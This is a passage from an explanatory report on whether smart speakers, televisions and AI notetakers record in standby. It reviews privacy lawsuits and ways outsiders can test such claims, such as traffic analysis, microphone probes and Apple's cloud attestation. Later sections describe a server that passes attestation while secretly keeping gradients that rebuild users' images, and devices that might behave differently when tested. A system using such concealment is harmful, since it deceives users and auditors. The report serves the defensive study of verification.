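| US case against Amazon | Amazon accepted an order and paid $25 million | It kept transcripts after deletion requests and gave too many employees access |
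| Lopez v. Apple | Apple kept deleting relevant recordings after the users sued, and paid $95 million to settle | Outsiders heard private conversations of the people suing; adverts followed from them |
| Google Assistant | Google agreed to pay $68 million | It recorded people without consent, in some cases to improve its software |
| Garner v. Amazon | Amazon disclosed that false wakes occur and that it keeps the recordings | Whether recording them was intentional; whether Amazon failed to delete data |
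| Paris inquiry | Prosecutors referred the case to the cybercrime office | Whether Apple broke French law |

The practices that the companies acknowledged and the government's allegations about Alexa recordings all concern sound that a device sent or stored after waking, whether or not anyone had meant to wake it. Companies kept these recordings, let people listen to them and used them to improve their products. Nobody in these cases has proved that a speaker secretly streamed everything it heard in standby.

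That fits the laboratory measurements, which also found no sign of constant uploading. The lawsuits add a little evidence, because plaintiffs' lawyers in *Garner* and the Google case spent years demanding internal documents and would have had good reason to publicise any proof of secret recording. But most of what the companies hand over stays confidential, and the lawyers were mainly looking for false activations. The settlement in the Google case left unresolved the allegation that came closest to deliberate listening, that Google's devices activated to gather speech data.

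The cases also provide little evidence about the scale of the harm. It is not publicly known how many accidental clips people heard at any of the three companies. In *Garner*, people heard none of the plaintiffs' accidental clips, but the plaintiffs are only a few of Amazon's millions of customers. Apple's deletions removed the best evidence about Siri, and both big cases settled without a trial at which witnesses might have explained how often reviewers heard a quarrel or a medical appointment.

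The main fault appears to be that makers treated accidental recordings like any others, when they could have discarded them as soon as they recognised the mistake. Amazon often can recognise it, because its second check rejects many false wakes. A stricter version of the European guidelines' rule on accidental recordings, requiring Amazon to delete such clips at once, would have prevented much of what the plaintiffs complained of, but Amazon would have lost the examples most useful for reducing the errors. Makers could get those examples from customers who volunteer.

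### Televisions that watch the screen

Among the products that American authorities have pursued, smart televisions are the most similar to screen-memory tools. Many use automatic content recognition, which samples what is on the screen and compares it with a database of known programmes. It works for a cable channel, a DVD or a games console because the software analyses the picture and doesn't need to identify its source.

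In February 2017 the television maker Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and New Jersey. They alleged that since 2014 Vizio had collected second-by-second viewing data from 11 million sets without viewers' consent and sold it to other companies, with details such as age, sex and income attached. The setting that controlled the collection was called "Smart Interactivity", and its description mentioned programme offers and suggestions but no tracking. Vizio had to delete most of the data it had gathered and to ask clearly for consent in future. It later paid $17 million to settle a class action by its customers.

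Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chair, supported the charge that Vizio had deceived its customers. But she questioned the separate claim that tracking what people watch without consent is unfair. Under the FTC's statute, an unfairness claim requires a substantial injury. Her doubt matters for newer products whose makers describe their screen capture honestly. Those makers have not deceived anyone, so whether the capture can still be unlawful depends on how serious an injury it is to have one's viewing, reading or messages recorded.

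Texas went further in December 2025, when it sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL. The state alleged that software on their televisions could capture an image of the screen every half-second without proper consent. At that rate, four hours of viewing would produce 28,800 images. These images identify programmes and reveal much less than Microsoft's Recall or OpenAI's Computer History can, but they could include a family's email if someone connected a laptop to the television. A judge temporarily barred Hisense from collecting such data from Texans.

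Vizio's sets had no wake word, so the company could not blame false activations, and the government objected to the capture itself. A smart speaker records private conversations by mistake, but a television with content recognition, or a watch that summarises its surroundings, captures what people watch or say when it is working properly. A future case against an all-day notetaker would therefore probably resemble the Vizio case more than *Lopez* or *Garner*, and would depend more on whether the people it captures had agreed than on how often the device makes mistakes.

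## How a standby claim can be checked

Most of the cases against makers turned on what the companies had disclosed or admitted. Someone who lives with a smart speaker usually has only an assurance that it listens for nothing but its name. Nobody can test that assurance as it stands, because it combines four separate claims. Until somebody says the wake word, the device:

- sends nothing made from what it hears to any other machine
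- keeps nothing after its buffer has moved on
- infers nothing except whether the wake word occurred
- does nothing that reaches its owner or anyone else

A speaker that saved near activations but never uploaded them would break only the claim about keeping audio. A single counterexample disproves any of the claims, but no finite test can prove one. A method that works well for testing one claim may be useless for testing another.

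### Watching the network

The claim about sending is the easiest to start with because a home speaker usually sends data to its maker through a router the owner controls. Dubois and colleagues connected their speakers to a server that acted as the router and saved the traffic. Encryption hid the traffic's contents but not its size or timing.

Continuous sound is hard to hide in a traffic record. Even at 16 kilobits a second, 16 hours of it comes to about 115 MB, which a tester would notice by adding up the day's traffic. Text is much easier to hide because, at the pace of television dialogue, a live transcript needs only about 13 bytes a second. That is roughly 3,500 times less than the 46.1 kB a second that counted as an activation of the Home Mini. A speaker could also store a whole day's transcript and send it while answering a real question, which would take 17 seconds at the Home Mini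 rate. A clean traffic record is therefore good evidence that a device isn't constantly streaming audio, but weak evidence that it isn't sending transcripts.

The 2020 experiment could also easily have missed an upload that a speaker made during start-up or delayed until the middle of the night. Before each episode, the researchers switched the speakers off and on, waited 90 seconds for them to start, and then began saving traffic. Episodes averaged 37 minutes. The gap in recording hardly matters for misactivations, which happen within seconds of the sound that causes them. A test for delayed uploads would have to leave the speakers running and record continuously for weeks.

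A tester could also run two identical speakers for a month, one beside a radio and one in a silent room. If the one beside the radio sent more data, even after the tester subtracted the traffic from visible misactivations, something it sent depended on what it heard. A maker could defeat this comparison by padding the traffic so that every speaker always sent the same amount.

### Lights and logs

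Traffic is more informative when combined with other signals. Dubois and colleagues treated a speaker's light as evidence that it was interpreting sound, a burst of traffic as evidence that it was sending sound, and an entry in the company's log as evidence that the company had stored the sound. A burst of traffic with no light suggests a fault or concealment.

However, the maker controls both the light and the log, so comparing them with network traffic catches bugs more reliably than deceit. The comparison also misses anything that produces no signal, such as Google's near activations, which stay on the device and turn on no light.

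### Planted phrases

A tester can also say something distinctive near a device without waking it, then look for it in adverts, suggestions, the assistant's later answers, or the data the company hands over on request. This is one of the few inexpensive methods that can reveal whether a device on standby keeps what it hears or draws inferences from it. To test whether the device also acts on what it hears, the tester can promise aloud to send somebody figures by Friday, then watch the outbox and calendar of an account set up for the purpose.

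An invented word used as the test phrase rules out coincidence, but speech recognition may garble it and a summary may drop it. A real subject is more likely to be recorded correctly and kept, but adverts for it may appear anyway. The people who sued Apple over adverts for trainers and restaurants could not show that this hadn't happened. A tester can deal with this by drawing one subject at random from a list of 20 unusual ones and asking somebody who doesn't know the choice to identify it from the adverts. Somebody guessing has a 1 in 20 chance of being right once and a 1 in 400 chance of being right twice in a row.

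In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Apple's servers. They built a chat program that sent each question without the earlier ones, so an answer that drew on an earlier question would have suggested that the servers had stored it. They found no such answers.

If a planted phrase never resurfaces, that is weak evidence that the company didn't keep it. The company could store the phrase for years, or use it to train a model, without ever showing it to the person who said it.

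### Sensing a live microphone

Sometimes the claim is that a microphone is completely off, as when someone mutes a speaker or closes a meeting on a laptop. *TickTock* (Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check this from outside the case. A digital microphone turns sound into numbers in time with a clock signal, an electrical pulse that repeats up to several million times a second. Most laptops supply this signal only while the microphone is recording. Cables and connectors leak a little of it as electromagnetic radiation, which a probe resting on the case can pick up.

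Each device model needs one preparatory scan. The tester moves the probe around the case with the microphone on and then off, finds the frequency that appears only when the microphone is on, and marks the spot where the leak is strongest. Later checks only need to measure that frequency at that spot.

The probe worked on 27 of 30 laptops. The other three were MacBooks, whose aluminium cases and short cables probably keep most of the signal from leaking. On the 27, the probe detected a live microphone in 99.6% of 17,550 readings and raised no false alarms in another 17,550 with the microphone off. Malware can't evade it by turning off the on-screen indicator, because the microphone still needs its clock signal.

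The detector's main weakness is that microphones and loudspeakers can share a clock. Playing sound set off the detector on 20 of the 27 laptops, so a laptop playing a film would appear to be recording even with its microphone off. It did better on the six models from 2019 or later, correctly reading "off" 83.4% of the time during playback.

Smart speakers were much harder to check. Of the eight that Ramesh and colleagues tested, only two had a clock that ran when the speaker was listening and stopped when they muted it. Two gave no usable signal. On the other four, including the Google Home Mini and the HomePod mini, the clock kept running after they pressed mute. Ramesh and colleagues think these four probably mute in software, but the running clock doesn't prove it, since a switch that cut the microphone's data line and left its clock running would give the same result.

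The probe can't test any of the four claims for a speaker in standby, because the microphone has to be on and the probe can't tell whether the device saves or discards the sound. The microphone's clock speed might offer a clue. Some microphones have a slower mode suited to wake-word listening, with a clock between 512 kHz and 1 MHz, and the Home Mini's clock ran at 768 kHz. A jump to a faster clock could mean that a device had started recording at higher quality. But speech from the slower mode is probably good enough to transcribe, so a steady slow clock would not rule out that the device is saving speech.

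### Physical switches

A switch that cuts the microphone's power gives a stronger guarantee. Purism has designed laptops with such switches, and MacBooks from 2019 onward disconnect the microphone in hardware when the lid is closed. While the microphone's power is off, all four claims hold for new sound, because a device can't send, keep, interpret or act on sound it never sensed. They may not hold for older material, since a notetaker could still upload yesterday's summary.

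The owner needs to know that the switch cuts power to the microphone. An owner with a probe can partly check this, and someone with the right skills can open the case and trace the wires. If the wiring is right, a later software update can't change it. But a speaker can't respond to its name with its microphone off, so the switch lets people leave standby and doesn't show what the speaker does during it.

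### Reading the code

Reading a device's software is the only direct way to see what the device keeps and infers. Researchers can sometimes do this without the maker's help, as Schönherr and colleagues did when they found the Echo's thresholds. A maker can also pay for a review. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's counterpart to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Its reviewers checked, among other things, which data the system's rules allow to leave and whether a crash report could expose private data. Although Google gave them documentation, pointers to the code and a dedicated chat for questions, they listed several components that they had covered only in part.

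Readers of such a review have to trust the reviewers and can't repeat the work. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open alternative, notes that Google's code is closed and that outsiders have no compiled program to examine.

Inspecting code is a better way to check what an agent stores than what it infers. An inspector can trace every place where a program writes a file, but a neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. An inspector can still learn something from the network's size and outputs. Apple's early wake-word detector could report only about twenty classes of sound, so an inspector could see that it could not report an argument or an illness. A language model can put almost any conclusion into words, and inspecting its weights would rule out very little.

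### Attestation, step by step

Even a perfect inspection leaves open whether the inspected program is the one in use. Attestation is cryptographic evidence, signed by hardware, of which software a machine is running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company applies it to the servers that now write Siri Recap's summaries:

1. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacture, seals the server and checks it again at the data centre, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. It then certifies keys tied to the server's Secure Enclave, a security processor that never releases them.
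2. When the server starts, it loads only code that Apple has signed. The hardware takes a measurement of this code, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code.
3. Apple publishes the measurement of every release in a public log. It can add entries, but it can't remove one without detection.
4. When a phone has a request, Apple's system offers it a small group of servers, without knowing whose phone it is. Each server supplies a signed statement of its measurement.
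5. The phone checks the certificate and the signature, and looks for the measurement in the log.
6. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.
7. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it. At every restart, the server also discards the keys to its disk, which makes anything left there unreadable.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the phone's test as a formula. For a program B with measurement m(B), and a log L:

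accept B if the signature on m(B) is valid and m(B) ∈ L

This solves two problems that ordinary testing can't. An update changes the measurement, so Apple can't secretly replace the software after researchers have examined it. Apple also can't give one targeted person a special version without entering it in the log, where anyone might notice it.

### What outsiders can inspect in Apple's cloud

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can check the log for consistency, download the compiled programs behind each release, and run, modify and debug them in a virtual machine with demonstration models. Apple has published source code for selected parts, including the program that filters the logs a server may send out. It pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs an intruder's code on the system, and up to $250,000 for one that exposes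 a user's request.

These arrangements go well beyond what Google offers, but they have gaps. Apple promises to publish each program within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. A server could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine its software. Because the log entry commits Apple to that exact software, anyone who later found misconduct could prove it, but this would not protect the people whose requests the server had already handled.

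Dittmar and colleagues add that the builds are not reproducible, so nobody can compile the published source and get the program that Apple ships. Researchers have to analyse compiled code, from which Apple has removed the names that would make it easier to follow.

Reverse-engineering the software on Apple's devices showed that it used the published protocol, but the servers did not always behave as documented. A one-time token, meant to authorise a single request, worked between two and five times. The servers accepted tokens from a different device, although Apple's documentation described a check that should have caught this. They also skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code. None of these flaws exposed anyone's request, but they show that reading the source code was not enough to predict what the service did.

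The check may have been skipped because Apple had turned it off through a setting. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, has a copy of the topic list from Apple's security guide. The list includes properties that Apple can configure while a server is running. If settings can change how an attested program behaves, inspectors need to see the settings too. Apple thanked Dittmar and colleagues for their reports but changed only its documentation.

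They also found that an iPhone or Mac automatically decides whether to use the cloud, doesn't tell the user at the time, and has no setting that restricts Apple's AI features to the device. Users can look up the record afterwards to check the claim about sending, but they may not know when there is something to check.

### Whom attestation still asks people to trust

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) raised the more basic objection that Apple in effect owns the keys behind the attestation. A phone uses the signature to decide whether to trust a server, but Apple designed the chip, certified its keys, signed the software and runs the log. Attestation protects strongly against a rogue employee or an intruder, but less against a decision by Apple itself.

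The newest part of the system partly answers this. In June 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google's cloud, with Nvidia and Intel hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the hardware. At launch it was still phasing in the full protections. Husain and Nguyen point out that users now have to trust more companies and supply chains, although any one company would find it harder to cheat alone.

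Anonymity also depends on separate companies. A relay hides each phone's internet address from Apple. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Fastly and Cloudflare run the relays, and either could collude with Apple to identify a user and steer that person's request to a compromised server. The post also mentions that Trail of Bits found a flaw in Meta's similar service that could have exposed users' identities.

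### Identity is not behaviour

Attestation shows which program is running but doesn't show that the program behaves well. To demonstrate this, Husain and Nguyen built two small servers that imitated the checks in Apple's system. Both resized photographs, but one also secretly kept data from each photograph. The researchers put both programs in the log that the client checks, so both passed its test, and they returned identical files for 27 photographs. When the researchers removed the dishonest program from the log, the client rejected it, so the checks were working as designed.

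The dishonest server kept a gradient, the set of numbers that tells a neural network how to adjust itself after seeing an example. For one example x and one unit in the network's first layer, the gradient of the weights equals the gradient of the bias multiplied by x. Dividing one by the other therefore recovers the input:

x = (gradient of the weights) / (gradient of the bias)

The researchers recovered every picture almost exactly, at the 64 × 64 pixel size the network had used. Each gradient was about 48 kB. The extra work added at most 2.1 milliseconds to the median reply time.

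Husain and Nguyen did not test Apple's servers and do not accuse Apple of doing this. Their experiment also left out most of Apple's defences. Outsiders can study Apple's programs and might find such code. The servers lose their disk keys at each restart and can send out only logs of a kind Apple has specified in advance, so a program that kept data would also need a way to get it out. The experiment shows that a phone's verification of a server does not prove the server kept nothing, and that somebody must also have read the program.

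Standby claims are getting harder to check as the system grows. The topic list on ConductAtlas now includes an agent that holds conversations over several turns, uses tools and keeps a limited amount of information from one request to the next. The promise "nothing kept after the response" was simple to check, but inspectors of such an agent also have to establish how much it keeps and for how long.

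### The watch's sealed compartment

For the cloud stage of Siri Recap, Apple says that "independent security experts can verify this promise at any time". It makes no such offer for the Secure Exclave, the isolated part of the chip where the watch and the phone handle the sound. Fortuna, who learned from forensic work to treat "we don't have access" as a claim to verify, also credits Apple with inviting outside audits of only the cloud.

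This leaves the more sensitive half of the process harder to check. Apple's servers receive condensed text, while the exclave handles everybody's actual words. The isolation that protects the exclave from apps and thieves also keeps inspectors out. Outsiders can check that the phone's ordinary storage holds no recordings and that the phone sends no steady stream of sound, but they can't see whether the exclave deletes sound as soon as Apple says it does, or what else the models inside it infer before then.

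TidBITS's *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide* defends taking Apple at its word, arguing that researchers and criminals examine its products constantly, so a lie about security would come out. That is a good reason to doubt a large, lasting deception, which many people inside Apple would also have to keep quiet. It is less reassuring about mistakes. The flaws in the token checks lasted until a university team went looking for them, even though they were in the part of the system that Apple had opened to researchers.

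### How long a clean test has to run

Suppose a tester plays conversation to a speaker for T hours, watches for some forbidden event, such as an upload with no light, and sees none. The speaker might still do it occasionally. If such events happen independently at an average rate of r an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

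e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

| Clean hours | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 24 (one day) | 91 a month |
| 168 (one week) | 13 a month |
| 536 | 4 a month |
| 2,190 (about 90 days) | 1 a month |
| 26,280 (three years) | 1 a year |

Even a 536-hour test, as long as the 2020 misactivation study, could not rule out a secret upload every two weeks. Ruling out one a month takes about 90 days of testing with no uploads detected.

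The limit is lower if events happen only when people are talking. For a household that talks for four hours a day, 536 hours of dialogue limit the rate to about 0.7 a month. If the tester's method detects only half of the events, though, every figure in the table doubles. The 536 hours also combine speakers in Boston and London, which had few misactivations in common. Each site supplied 268 hours, enough to exclude only rates above about eight a month.

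Running 90 speakers for a day gives as many hours as running one for 90 days and is much more practical, but this would miss anything a speaker does only after weeks in one home, such as building a profile.

A device might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In 2015, regulators exposed Volkswagen's diesel cars for recognising emissions tests and running more cleanly during them. A speaker could do the same, and a test bench is easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues reset their speakers to factory settings, gave them new accounts and played them television from a pair of loudspeakers, so they describe their results as "out of the box" behaviour over a few months. There is no sign that any speaker changed its behaviour for the test, but a careful tester would also use older accounts in occupied homes.

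A 90-day test covers only the software that ran during those 90 days, and the maker can update it the next day. Without a public log of releases, the owner may not know that the result no longer applies.

### What can be shown now, and what would help

| Claim | What outsiders can show | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing else | A speaker does not stream sound continuously | It does not send text in small or delayed uploads |
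| Keeps nothing else | Ordinary storage holds no recordings; Apple's cloud runs a listed release | Sealed chips and servers delete what they process |
| Infers nothing else | A small detector can report only a few kinds of sound, if researchers can read it | Larger models draw no other conclusions |
| Does nothing else | No visible action occurred more often than the length of the test can exclude | The agent does not act rarely, or save actions for its next call |

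The claim that a device on standby takes no action is the easiest to check, because an action has to reach somebody. It is hardest to check that the device makes no inferences, and better instruments won't help much, since an inference need not leave any trace outside the device. Makers could make checking easier by building devices that can do less without being observed.

For a wake-word speaker, the simplest design would put the detector on a separate chip with a few seconds of temporary memory, no permanent storage, and a single line to the rest of the device that carries only "wake" or "don't wake". The chip would have almost no way to pass on anything else it inferred. A light on the same line would show every wake, including any used to send other information. An inspector could check the wiring once for each speaker model instead of reviewing every software update.

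The speaker could also give its owner a readable copy of everything it sends. A tester could then compare the size of those copies with the traffic at the router, rather than just looking for suspicious peaks. Any large excess would need explaining, although a small one could still contain undisclosed text.

Neither measure is enough for a notetaker, which has to interpret speech to work. Its maker could do on the device what Apple does in the cloud, logging every release of the software that handles sound and publishing the compiled programs. For the servers, Husain and Nguyen go further and recommend giving the program only temporary memory, with permanent storage and outgoing connections switched off unless independent reviewers have approved them. These limits are easier to check than the maker's intentions, because a reviewer can confirm that the program can't save or send data without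 examining everything it might compute.

Makers may object that publishing their software would help competitors and attackers. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which the source code is audited but stays secret, and the audit result is cryptographically tied to the program that attestation reports. A phone could then check that its server runs a program that an auditor has found to keep nothing. People would still have to trust the auditor, but they could choose one that doesn't sell the device.
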